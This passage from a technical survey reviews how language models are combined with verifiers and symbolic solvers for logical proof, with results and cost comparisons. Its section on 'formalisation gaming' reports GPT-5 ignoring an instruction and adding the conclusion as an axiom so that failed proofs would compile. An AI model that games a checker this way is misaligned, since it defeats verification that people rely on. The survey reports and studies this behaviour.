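| R1, F1 → Anne is quiet | 0.95 | 0.95 | Adds a conclusion |
| R2, F2, Anne is quiet → Anne is kind | 0.90 | 0.90 | Replaces the step from R4 and raises the goal's score to 0.90 |

The program ignores a new step if its conclusion already has a proof with an equal or higher score. This rule also prevents circular proofs. For example, a step from "Anne is young" back to "Anne is quiet" could score at most 0.90, so it couldn't replace a derivation that scores 0.95. The program stops when a round changes nothing, and returns the best proof of the goal it has found.

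Beam search permanently discards a trace outside the top B, whereas the graph keeps "Anne is quiet" available for any later proof. The graph also lets one proof use a conclusion that the prover reached while working on another.

### How much the verifier and the search contributed

On EntailmentBank with distractors, NLProofS got 33.3% of proofs fully correct, compared with 27.7% for METGEN, the previous best system. That is a difference of about 19 of the 340 test questions. NLProofS also beat an EntailmentWriter model about 15 times its size, which scored 25.6%. It picked exactly the right premises for 58.8% of questions, compared with 46.1% for METGEN. METGEN, which had the advantage of additional training data, did slightly better (8.6% to 6.9%) when the systems had to find their premises in the whole corpus.

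The verifier and the search don't account for most of this lead, as Yang and colleagues' tests with parts of the system removed make clear:

| Version of NLProofS | EntailmentBank with distractors, % of proofs fully correct | RuleTaker up to depth 3, % of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3 | 99.3 |
| Search with the verifier's score only | 29.7 | 99.3 |
| Search with the prover's score only | 31.9 | 67.0 |
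| No search, one step at a time | 31.8 | 64.3 |
| No search, whole proof at once | 27.1 | 54.8 |

On EntailmentBank, the prover alone scored 31.8%, 4.1 points above METGEN. Search and verification together added 1.5 points, about as much as the standard deviation between training runs. Relying on the verifier's score alone was worse than not searching.

NLProofS needed its verifier to work on the open-world version of RuleTaker, which includes the label "unknown". It tries to prove both the statement and its negation, and a simple classifier then chooses the answer from the two proof scores. The prover trained only on valid proofs of provable statements, so it never learned to assign low scores to bad ones. It may produce a confident proof that Anne is not young even when the premises don't support it. Every goal in EntailmentBank is provable, so a system tested there doesn't need to be able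 to reject a proof. Even with its verifier, NLProofS did no better on RuleTaker than the iterative ProofWriter, which scored 99.8%.

The EntailmentBank metric probably understates what the verifier contributes, because it gives no credit for a valid step that differs from the reference. Yang and colleagues judged sampled steps by hand and found 77% valid with search, 65% without it, and 43% for EntailmentWriter. If errors were independent, all the steps in a three-step proof would be valid 46% of the time with search, 27% without it, and 8% with EntailmentWriter. Proofs on the validation questions averaged 2.9 steps with search and 2.7 without it, compared with 3.2 in the reference proofs. The improvement from search was clearer on questions that needed long proofs.

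The 77% figure suggests that a model that sees the goal can produce steps about as valid as those of a model that doesn't, if a verifier checks them. SCSearch, which hides the goal, reached 82.3%, but different people judged its steps and its inference model had additional training data, so the gap is only weak evidence that hiding the goal works better.

To find the weakest component, Yang and colleagues gave each one access to the reference proof. The "oracle" prover adds the correct next steps to its list of candidates, and the oracle verifier gives those steps a score of 1 whenever they appear:

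| Version, tested on EntailmentBank validation questions with distractors | % of proofs fully correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prover and verifier | 37.1 |
| Oracle verifier only | 37.9 |
| Oracle prover only | 66.3 |
| Both | 75.2 |

A perfect verifier of the reference steps hardly helps if the prover never proposes them. When the prover does propose them, the better verifier adds another 8.9 points. Some of the 29-point gain from using an oracle prover must come from the metric, since an oracle that suggests reference steps steers the search towards the one tree that counts as correct, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Yang and colleagues say the prover needs more varied candidates, because it often proposes the same step more than once with the premises in a different order.

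*SymStep* (2026) reports a similar bottleneck in logic puzzles, where a conventional program checks each deduction. When the program also showed the language model which unknown had the fewest remaining possibilities, the model made only correct deductions, and the program rarely had to intervene.

### Step verifiers for prompted models

Newer verifiers check reasoning written by general-purpose language models. A model that scores the steps of a solution is now usually called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests scoring a solution by its lowest step score, the same rule that NLProofS uses.

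In the usual test, which is simpler than proof search, a language model writes several complete solutions and the verifier picks one. Unlike the proof graph, this method can't combine the sound first half of one solution with the sound second half of another.

Researchers still disagree about where the training examples should come from. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that deliberately altered steps contain artificial errors, a criticism that also applies to NLProofS's negative examples. They instead had language models solve formal logic and theorem-proving problems, and used conventional programs to label each step right or wrong. They trained verifiers on 40,000 of these steps, then used the verifiers to choose among seven solutions, scoring each solution by its weakest step.

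The gains on logic questions in ordinary English were modest. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 41.2% on the LogicNLI benchmark and from 58.6% to 60.1% on the FOLIO benchmark. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 44.4% to 49.6% on LogicNLI and fell from 64.0% to 63.5% on FOLIO. None of these changes was statistically significant. Training the Llama verifier on the logic steps alone raised LogicNLI accuracy to 46.0%, a significant improvement. Kamoi and colleagues also found that formal training can make a verifier too strict. One verifier gave a step in a mathematics problem a low score for rounding 5.444... to 5.44.

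*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) also uses altered proofs but builds them more carefully. It starts with a proof that a symbolic program has confirmed, inserts an error suited to the rule used at that step, and works out all later steps as if the error were true. For most types of error, the program also checks that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because a change that left the step sound could teach the verifier to reject good reasoning.

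Choosing among eight solutions with this verifier raised average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. A Qwen verifier trained on mathematics scored 61.0%, so the carefully built errors gave an advantage of only 0.5 percentage points.

Chi and Wang also asked leading language models to check 100 altered proofs of 7 to 10 steps:

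| Model | Steps judged correctly, % | First error located, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1 | 82.5 |

A verifier's mistakes also accumulate, because to locate the first error it has to accept every earlier step and then reject the faulty one. Both results in the last column are roughly what three or four independent judgments in a row would produce.

Verifiers can also fail by trusting a step that they should already have rejected. Suppose a chain of thought claims that Bob is kind, which nothing supports, and then concludes from R3 that Bob is young. The second inference is valid, but it depends on a bad premise. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the proposed method, ARES, judges each claim using only the claims that have already passed:

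```
repeat N times:
    accepted = the given premises
    for each claim in order:
        p = probability that the accepted sentences support the claim
        add the claim to accepted with probability p
score of a claim = its average p over the N runs
```

If "Bob is kind" gets a probability of 0.05, it is available as a premise in only about 5% of runs, so "Bob is young" also scores near 0.05. NLProofS would get the same result by taking a minimum. The two methods differ when the doubts are smaller. If each of two claims has a 0.9 chance of following from what comes before it, and the second has no other support, ARES gives the second about 0.81, the product, while NLProofS gives it 0.9.

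You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains of rules with one rule removed, which made every step after the gap unsound. With GPT-4o-mini judging each step individually, ARES scored 90.3% (an F1 score averaged over sound and unsound steps). The same model scored 62.8% when given the whole chain at once. ARES stayed at 89% or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to 30–40%.

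The advantage mostly disappears on PRMBench, where ARES scored 64.0% and the whole-chain judge 64.3%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge, ARES scored 63.6% and the whole-chain judge 67.5%. You et al. say that naturally occurring datasets contain few propagated errors and don't always label them. ARES also can't correct for a judge that is bad at evaluating single steps.

A verifier can also spend more computation on each judgment. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a verifier that writes out its reasoning before scoring a step. After training on as few as 8,000 labelled steps, it outperformed ordinary classifiers trained on far more. *VeryTrace* (2026) instead prompts a model to check each deduction, given its premises, stated rule and conclusion. The trace passes only if every step does, which is the weakest-link rule with yes-or-no scores.

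Some recent systems use the verifier's feedback to improve the reasoning. In *SAFE* (2026), the verifier checks each step against the supplied evidence. When it rejects a step, it explains the error and suggests a correction, and the language model then revises the step. This could help with the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in their prover, since an explanation gives the model something new to try, whereas a low score only rules out a candidate. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a symbolic solver's verdicts contribute to the score that guides the search. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker's verdicts as rewards during training, so that the model learns to write sound steps before any search begins.

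## Letting a symbolic program do or check the inference

A trained verifier can still accept an invalid step. A symbolic solver applies fixed logical rules, so it accepts only steps that follow, but it can't process English, so a language model must first translate the sentences into logic. SymBa does this one statement at a time, whenever its solver can't continue the proof. Many other systems translate the whole problem before the solver starts.

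Two systems from 2023 established this approach. One, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), has a language model write the problem in a formal language, runs a solver on the formal version, and turns the result into an ordinary answer. The solver depends on the kind of problem. ProofWriter questions go to Pyke, a program that reasons by forward and backward chaining, while puzzles about the order of books on a shelf go to a constraint solver. If the solver returns an error message, the language model uses it to revise the formulas. Pan and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought on five datasets.

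*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) always uses first-order logic and a solver called Prover9. It samples ten translations of each problem, runs Prover9 on each, discards those with syntax errors, and returns the most common answer.

### The Anne example in logic

A correct translation of the example looks like this:

```
F1: Cold(anne)      F2: Rough(anne)      F3: Quiet(bob)

R1: for all x, Cold(x) → Quiet(x)
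R2: for all x, Quiet(x) and Rough(x) → Kind(x)
R3: for all x, Kind(x) → Young(x)
R4: for all x, Rough(x) → Kind(x)
R5: for all x, Quiet(x) → Tall(x)

Goal: Young(anne)
```

Prover9 works by contradiction. It assumes that the goal is false and looks for a clash with the premises:

1. Assume that Anne is not young. By R3, kind people are young, so Anne is not kind.
2. By R4, rough people are kind, so Anne is not rough.
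3. F2 states that Anne is rough, which is a contradiction.

If the premises are true, Anne must therefore be young. To test whether a statement is false, the solver tries to prove its opposite in the same way. For "Bob is young", both attempts fail, so the answer is "uncertain".

The solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas. It can't guarantee that the formulas mean the same as the sentences, and Pan and colleagues claim faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. Small mistakes in translation can have quite different effects:

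| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| R2 has "or" in place of "and" | The solver proves that Bob is young, because he is quiet |
| R4 is reversed, so that kind people are rough | The solver still proves that Anne is young, by proof A |
| R2 and R4 use "Kind" but R3 uses "KindPerson" | "Anne is young" becomes uncertain |

All three translations can be grammatical, in which case the solver would not return an error message and Logic-LM's repair method would not help. LINC's vote helps only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistake in most of its ten attempts. The reversed R4 is especially hard to notice because the answer is right.

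### How much English the solvers can handle

Olausson and colleagues tested LINC on ProofWriter and on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in varied, natural English. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 with LINC answered 98.3% of questions correctly, 26 points more than with chain of thought, and its accuracy stayed near the maximum at every depth. On FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could be due to chance. LINC improved weaker models' scores on both sets. StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, rose from 41.8% to 56.0% on FOLIO.

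These gains come from the solver. When the models wrote the same kind of formulas but then had to answer without Prover9, they did no better than when they answered directly.

FOLIO is harder to translate because its sentences leave some information implicit. One problem includes the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Without a premise that Harry is a person, Prover9 can't conclude that he gained knowledge. In another problem, the model translated "Nazi German politician" as a single predicate, so Prover9 couldn't prove that the man was German. Syntax errors also affected 38% of StarCoder+'s translations and 13% of GPT-4's.

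Losing information in this way usually turns a provable statement into an uncertain one. LINC therefore missed more true and false statements than chain of thought did, but was right more often when it gave a definite answer. Chain of thought made different mistakes. In one problem, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answered "false" instead of "uncertain".

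The Harry example also raises a problem that better translation can't fully solve. The conclusion can't be proved from a literal translation unless the translator adds premises that the text doesn't contain. The EntailmentBank step about thick fur in winter has the same problem, since people accept it although no stated rule justifies it. Canoğlu and Qara (2026) add in *Prove What You Can* that reasoning about time, possibility, rules with exceptions, and arithmetic would each need a separate translator and solver.

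### Checking the pieces that translate

One bad formula can spoil the translation of a whole problem. Canoğlu and Qara's system, Hybrid Reasoning, translates smaller pieces and relies on the language model for the rest:

1. A language model writes a proof tree, lists the supporting sentences for each conclusion, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
2. The system translates each step separately, and Prover9 checks whether its conclusion follows from its supporting sentences. The system discards any step that fails.
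3. If the verdict is true or false, the system returns it unchanged. If it is uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the statement, and then its opposite, from the original premises and the steps that passed.

Suppose the model derives "Anne is quiet" from R1 and F1, then stops and answers "uncertain". Prover9 confirms the step, then proves "Anne is young" from the eight premises and the new conclusion. The answer changes to "true".

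Language models often fail by stopping a proof early. Canoğlu and Qara tested five language models, including small ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On ProverQA, whose problems need six to nine steps, the models answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the questions that had a definite answer. Most steps in these unfinished proofs were valid, but the proofs were about half as long as successful ones. The models rarely gave the opposite of the correct answer.

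The table gives the mean accuracy of the five models:

| Accuracy, % | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 | 100 |
| Canoğlu and Qara's own whole-problem translation | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 100 |

Translating the whole problem works very well on ProofWriter, whose English is built from templates, but does worse than chain of thought on FOLIO. Hybrid Reasoning has a clear advantage only on FOLIO and ProverQA. Its average lead over Logic-LM on those two datasets is about five points, which is statistically significant, but for individual models the lead is significant in only one of ten comparisons. Canoğlu and Qara ran Logic-LM without its step for repairing formulas and used chain of thought when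 translation failed. They describe this as Logic-LM's strongest setting, but its scores therefore include some answers produced by chain of thought.

Prover9 changed 378 uncertain verdicts, 326 of them to the correct answer. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 happened because the translated premises contradicted one another. In standard logic, a solver can prove any statement from contradictory premises.

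Most of the improvement remained when Prover9 received only the original premises. In principle the checked steps should add nothing, because whatever follows from them also follows from the premises. They can help if translating the whole problem lost a detail that translating a single step preserved. Consistent with this explanation, the checked steps raised accuracy on FOLIO and ProverQA but not on ProofWriter, where translation is easy.

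Hybrid Reasoning gives up some certainty for this accuracy, because it returns the model's "true" or "false" verdict even if every step behind it failed the check. The checks are still informative. On ProofWriter, the model's verdict was right 91.3% of the time when all its steps passed and 65.5% when only some did. Canoğlu and Qara acknowledge that whole-problem translation is better for users who need proof of each answer.

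A good step can also fail the check. Prover9 rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single if-then rule, but more than a fifth of those that combined several inferences or rephrased a sentence. Rephrasing is trivial for people, but a solver can't verify it without a formula linking the two wordings.

*SymStep* avoids most of the translation by restricting what the model can write. The model solves puzzles about who owns which pet or lives in which house, and makes one claim at a time in a fixed format such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities. When it accepts this claim, it removes the cat from everyone else's options and fills in any cell that has only one option left. If a claim would leave someone with no possible pet, the program rejects it and reports the conflict to the model.

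This check is weaker than a proof because the program tests only whether a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted. It can therefore accept a claim that no clue supports. In the Anne example, "Bob is young" would pass such a test because nothing contradicts it.

With Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the system solved 12 of 14 puzzles written for the paper and 28 of 35 from ZebraLogicBench, a published set. When the program also suggested which unknown to work on next, the system solved all 14 and 34 of the 35. In a separate test on six puzzles, the model reached a correct solution in every attempt with suggestions alone and in 72% of attempts with checking alone. It stalled in the other 28%.

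Chain of thought solved none of the puzzles in either set, including some with only two houses. A score of zero on such small puzzles is reason to suspect a problem with the answer format or the scoring. The paper says its baseline results for a larger model, Claude Sonnet, need re-evaluation with a corrected parser. *SymStep* includes no tests on FOLIO or ProofWriter, where a grid of possibilities would not be enough to represent the rules.

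### A prover's verdict as a training reward

A prover can also be useful before anyone asks the model a question. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with a prover as part of the reward. Their method, PRoSFI, has the model write each step in English and add a short structured record. For the last step of proof B, the record might be:

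```
id:            s2
dependencies:  R3, s1
rule:          modus ponens
conclusion:    Young(anne)
```

Here s1 is the earlier conclusion that Anne is kind. The prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the listed dependencies, of which there can be up to four. The model doesn't have to write a formal proof, which is too hard for it. When Chen and colleagues asked for complete proofs in Lean, a formal proof language, few compiled.

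| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, and every step passes | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, but some steps fail | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

They trained the model on 769 ProverQA problems, leaving out those with the answer "uncertain". For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward that depended on the final answer and the output format but not on the steps. The table shows the results on the hard ProverQA problems and on 128 new, more difficult ones:

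| | Hard: correct answer, % | Hard: correct answer and sound reasoning, % | New: correct answer, % | New: correct answer and sound reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Before training, the model had answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, with sound reasoning for 9.0%. Training that rewarded only correct answers doubled its accuracy, but about three-quarters of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning. PRoSFI greatly reduced that share without lowering accuracy. It had a similar effect on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. On puzzles with eight people, the share answered correctly with sound reasoning rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

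Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning to produce these soundness figures, and it can make mistakes. A trace can pass every formal check and still be unsound, because the English text may contain claims that the records leave out.

The experiment involves little translation. ProverQA comes with a formal version of each problem, and the prompt for the answer-only model gave the premises in formal language. Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a small model can learn to make valid inferences from a prover, but they don't show that the same model could turn ordinary English into the right formulas.

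### Proofs that compile but misstate the premises

If a model writes both the formulas and the proof, it could get a proof accepted by changing the formulas. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models do this. They had two reasoning models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, write Lean proofs for 303 problems given in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another logic dataset.

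An axiom in Lean is the equivalent of a premise. Lean compiles a proof only if every step is valid, but it accepts any axiom. A model that failed to prove "Anne is young" could add Young(anne) as an axiom, and the proof would compile.

Kim and colleagues call a formalisation faithful if its axioms preserve the meaning of the premises. They define formalisation gaming as an error that lets a proof compile when it would not have compiled under a faithful formalisation. The definition depends only on the error's effect, not on the model's intentions. Replacing "and" with "or" in R2 would count as gaming when the goal is "Bob is young", but splitting "kind" into two predicates would not, because it only makes proofs harder to find.

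In the first part of the experiment, the model wrote the axioms, the goal and the proof in one pass, under three sets of instructions:

- **Baseline:** the model decides for itself whether the statement is true, false or uncertain.
- **Directed:** the model must prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem runs twice, once for "true" and once for "false".
- **Nudged:** the instructions are the same as for the directed version, with a hint that a literal translation may not be sufficient and no example of reporting failure.

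Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in this part. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. In the baseline version, 94–98% of the definite answers were correct, and when the specified answer was wrong, the models mostly reported failure.

Claude Opus 4.5, used as a judge, classified the formalisation as unfaithful in 29 of 124 proofs that compiled but gave the wrong answer. The hint seems to have had an effect, since the unfaithful share was 35% in the nudged version and 16% in the other two combined, though the numbers are small.

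The 95 errors classified as faithful need an explanation, because a valid proof from correctly translated premises should give the right answer. One explanation is that some problems are defective. Eight FOLIO problems had errors, including a story that says both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Another is that the judge can miss mistranslations. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found that it had overlooked six subtle errors and rejected some correct translations. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the change. The evidence against widespread gaming therefore depends on a judge that is weakest at detecting subtle changes of meaning.

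### Separating formalisation from proving

In the second part of the experiment, one call to the model wrote the axioms and the goal, and another call wrote the proof. The second call received the finished axioms, the original English and an instruction not to change the axioms. The table compares the two approaches on FOLIO:

| | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
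|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the proof compiled, % | 85.3 | 69.9 | 86.6 | 76.4 |
| Definite answers that were correct, % | 93.8 | 70.5 | 93.9 | 78.2 |
| Problems with the same answer in all three runs, % | 93.6 | 71.9 | 92.1 | 68.3 |

Separating the two tasks made every figure worse. GPT-5 ignored the instruction and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, and its errors came from the first stage.

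A FOLIO problem about the Olympics shows the difference. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting a place with the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the goal. Its reasoning trace included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial. It answered "true", which matches the dataset, and the judge didn't detect the change.

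The two-stage design resembles the division between selection and inference, since one stage fixes the premises and the other must work from them. But Selection-Inference enforces the division with a program that passes on only the selected sentences. Kim and colleagues' second stage received the English text again and wrote out the complete code, including the axioms, with only an instruction not to change them. A program that attached the new proof to the original axioms would have blocked GPT-5's additions to them. Some of those runs would then have failed, which is the right result when the axioms don't support the goal.

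That change would not have affected DeepSeek-R1's translation of the medal premise. The first stage receives the conclusion along with the premises, much as a selection module receives the question, so it can adjust the premises to fit the conclusion. Hiding the conclusion would prevent this, but the premises and the conclusion might then use different predicates for the same idea. Kim and colleagues also point out that their second stage could not send a faulty formalisation back for correction, which may have made GPT-5 more likely to add what was missing.

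The separation made GPT-5's additions easy to detect, since a program can compare the axioms before and after the second stage. No comparably simple test exists for a mistranslation. Creswell and Shanahan's labels let a program copy each premise into the proof unchanged, but a formula is new text, and comparing it with the English sentence requires understanding both. For the Anne example, someone who reads logic could check all eight formulas in a minute or two and then rely on the solver for everything else. FOLIO problems have fewer premises, but checking their translations means deciding, for example, whether winning in Tokyo is the same as winning the Tokyo Olympics.

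## What a modular proof costs in model calls, time and compute

Chain of thought answers a question with one call to a language model. A modular reasoner makes a new call for every selection, inference or check, so the number of calls grows with the length of the proof and the number of alternatives it tries. This number is only a rough guide to time and compute, because some calls are much longer than others and some can run at the same time.

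### Counting the calls

The designs described so far need roughly these numbers of calls:

```
Selection by label       2n, or 3n with a halter
Selection by scoring     k × [N + (N + 1) + ... + (N + n − 1)] + n
Beam search              3 × [P + (n − 1) × B × P]
Backward chaining        at most 1 + 5G + 2R

n = steps                     N = sentences in the rule base
k = sentences picked a step   P = candidates per kept trace
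B = traces kept               G = different goals      R = rules tried
```

When the selection model outputs labels, each step takes one model call to select and one to infer. Creswell and Shanahan's halter adds a call after each step to decide whether to stop. On science questions, it adds one more to choose the answer.

The prompted version of Selection-Inference by Creswell and colleagues needs far more model calls, because the model scores every sentence in the context each time it picks one. Each step also adds a conclusion to the context. Starting with 20 sentences and making two picks per step, five steps take 220 scorings and five inferences. Each scoring takes less compute than an ordinary call, since the model only reads a short sentence without writing one.

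Beam search multiplies the number of candidate steps. Suppose the system keeps three traces, generates ten candidates for each, and runs for five steps. The first step starts from a single empty trace, so it has ten candidates, and each of the other four has 30, for a total of 130. Each candidate needs three calls, one each for selection, inference and the value function's score, which makes 390 calls. The halter adds up to 15 more if it checks only the traces that the search keeps. Without search, the same five steps would take 15 calls, including the halter's.

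The number of model calls in backward chaining depends on how many rules match each goal. In LAMBADA, one call lists the conclusions of all the rules. Each goal then takes up to four calls for Fact Check and one for Rule Selection. Each rule the program tries takes one call for Goal Decomposition and, if the sub-goals succeed, another for Sign Agreement. Proving "Anne is young" with proof B takes 17 calls, and searching for a proof of "Bob is young", which has none, takes 21.

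The number of goals can grow very quickly with search depth. If two rules match every goal and each has two conditions, a search to depth 5 could generate 1,365 goals. Caching prevents most of this growth when goals repeat. The Anne example has six attributes, so a search about Anne involves at most six different goals at any depth.

### Waiting for the previous answer

A server can run many calls at once if none needs another's result. The scoring calls for one pick are independent, and so are the ten candidates for a step in beam search. But the inference module can't start until it has a selection, and the next selection can't start until it has the new conclusion. The table counts the calls and the rounds that must run one after another when each method proves "Anne is young" in two steps. The iterative ProofWriter takes longer because it derives everything.

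| Method | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 1 |
| Ten translations for a solver, as in LINC | 10 | 1 |
| Selection by label, with halter | 6 | 6 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | 6 | 6 |
| Selection by scoring | 36 | 6 |
| LAMBADA | 17 | 17 |
| Beam search (three traces, ten candidates) | 126 | 8 |

If every round took half a second, LAMBADA would need 8.5 seconds and beam search four, even though beam search makes seven times as many calls. Beam search would still use far more computation. Kazemi and colleagues list the dependence between calls as a limitation of LAMBADA and leave a version with batched calls to future work. Batching questions from different users keeps the hardware busy, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one user.

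Modular systems also read the same text repeatedly. If the instructions, worked examples and rule base take 1,000 tokens, an inference prompt takes 300, and each selection or conclusion takes 20, a three-step run with labels reads 3,900 tokens and writes 120, for a total of 4,020. Chain of thought might write the same 120 tokens after reading the prompt once, for a total of 1,120. A server can avoid some of the extra computation by storing its work on the repeated part of a prompt.

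### Measured calls and seconds

Kazemi and colleagues found that Selection-Inference made 3.8 times as many model calls as LAMBADA on ProofWriter at depth 1, and 11.8 times as many at depth 5. They also say that LAMBADA makes many more calls than chain of thought. Because of the cost, they used only the first 1,000 ProofWriter test questions, and they left Selection-Inference out of the ParaRules comparison partly because it needed so many calls.

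The ratio of 11.8 probably depends on how Selection-Inference picks its sentences. If it made one call per sentence picked, five steps would take about 15 to 20 calls. LAMBADA would then have made fewer than two calls per question, which is too few because it needs two just to check one fact. The ratios make more sense if Kazemi and colleagues counted each scoring of a sentence as a call. With 20 sentences and two picks a step, Selection-Inference would then make 41 calls for one step and 225 for five, and LAMBADA would make about 11 and 19. Selection by label with a halter would need 15 calls for five steps, so LAMBADA, at an estimated 19, would have no advantage over it.

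Yang and colleagues measured time instead of calls. They ran EntailmentBank questions with distractors one at a time, with ten candidates per step:

| Version of NLProofS | Seconds per question | Proofs fully correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 1.9 | 27.1 |
| One step at a time, no search | 2.2 | 31.8 |
| Search without the verifier's score | 3.3 | 31.9 |
| Full system | 4.4 | 33.3 |

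Over the 340 test questions, writing proofs one step at a time took about 100 seconds longer than writing them whole and produced about 16 more correct proofs. Adding search took about 750 seconds more and produced about five more correct proofs. Search therefore seems to add little for the time it takes, though this metric probably understates its benefit.

Some of the search time is unavoidable. NLProofS stops only after a round that changes nothing, so even a perfect first proof requires another round of generating and checking steps. On RuleTaker, it also has to search for proofs of both the statement and its negation.

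### Eighteen months of models on PrOntoQA

*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (September 2025), by Lachlan McGinness and Peter Baumgartner, compares leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. The models answered up to 300 true-or-false PrOntoQA questions that needed one, two or three steps. The questions included distractors and premises that contradicted common knowledge, such as "Each sheep is a feline."

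McGinness and Baumgartner tried six prompts. One gave only the problem, two asked for chain of thought (one with a worked example and one without), and three explained how to reason forward, backward or by the magic set method. They also checked whether the reasoning was complete, that is, whether it included every fact and rule the proof needed. They developed 118 text patterns to find these facts and rules and reviewed 835 responses by hand.

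In the table, completeness is the share of correct answers with complete reasoning, and tokens are those the model wrote:

| Model | Problem only: correct, % | Problem only: complete, % | Problem only: tokens | Forward instructions: correct, % | Forward instructions: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47.0 | 9.0 | 20 | 69.0 | 542 |
| Gemini (2023) | 48.0 | 0 | 3 | 72.0 | 388 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 95.0 | 311 |
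| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3 | 59.7 | 88 | 98.3 | 423 |
| Claude (2024) | 83.0 | 77.0 | 316 | 97.3 | 455 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3 | 90.6 | 300 | 95.3 | 706 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94.3 | 99.0 | 1,812 | 97.0 | 2,025 |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7 | 99.3 | 891 | 100 | 1,295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7 | 100 | 214 | 100 | 1,262 |

The 100% for o3 covers only 123 problems, and a second table in the paper lists 89.7%, not 98.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it received only the problem.

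Given only the problem, the 2023 models mostly wrote just "True" or "False". GPT-4o and Claude wrote out their reasoning without being asked, and McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the progress between 2023 and 2024 to this. When the prompt explained how to reason, no 2024 model did significantly better than GPT-4. The 2025 models, trained to reason before they answer, came close to 100% accuracy but used many more tokens. With forward instructions, DeepSeek R1 scored two points higher than GPT-4 and wrote 6.5 times as much.

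Instructions to reason backward were less effective at controlling the order of the steps. With these instructions, GPT-4 answered 98.7% of questions correctly, but only 45.7% of those correct answers gave the steps in backward order, compared with 96.7% for DeepSeek R1. LAMBADA doesn't rely on the model to follow such instructions, because a program selects the next goal.

### A small model with a solver

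McGinness and Baumgartner also had small models translate the problems for Z3, the symbolic solver. The model writes the facts, rules and query in a fixed format, and a parser turns them into a Z3 program. In the version with repair, Z3 tests both the query and its negation. If Z3 returns the same result for both, the translation must contain an error, and the model tries again.

To compare the cost, they calculated the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations that a model performs. A simple formula came within 10% of the detailed calculation in every test:

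```
FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × (tokens read + tokens written)
```

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Only 37 billion of DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters are active, so it used less computation than the smaller Llama 3.1 405B.

| System | Total tokens | FLOPs, trillions | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, problem only | 1,928 | 148 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, forward instructions | 2,531 | 195 | 97.0 |
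| Llama 3.1 405B, problem only | 216 | 173 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, forward instructions | 945 | 763 | 98.3 |
| Phi-4 14B with Z3, three examples and repair | 1,899 | 53 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B with Z3, one example and repair | 1,281 | 36 | 99.7 |
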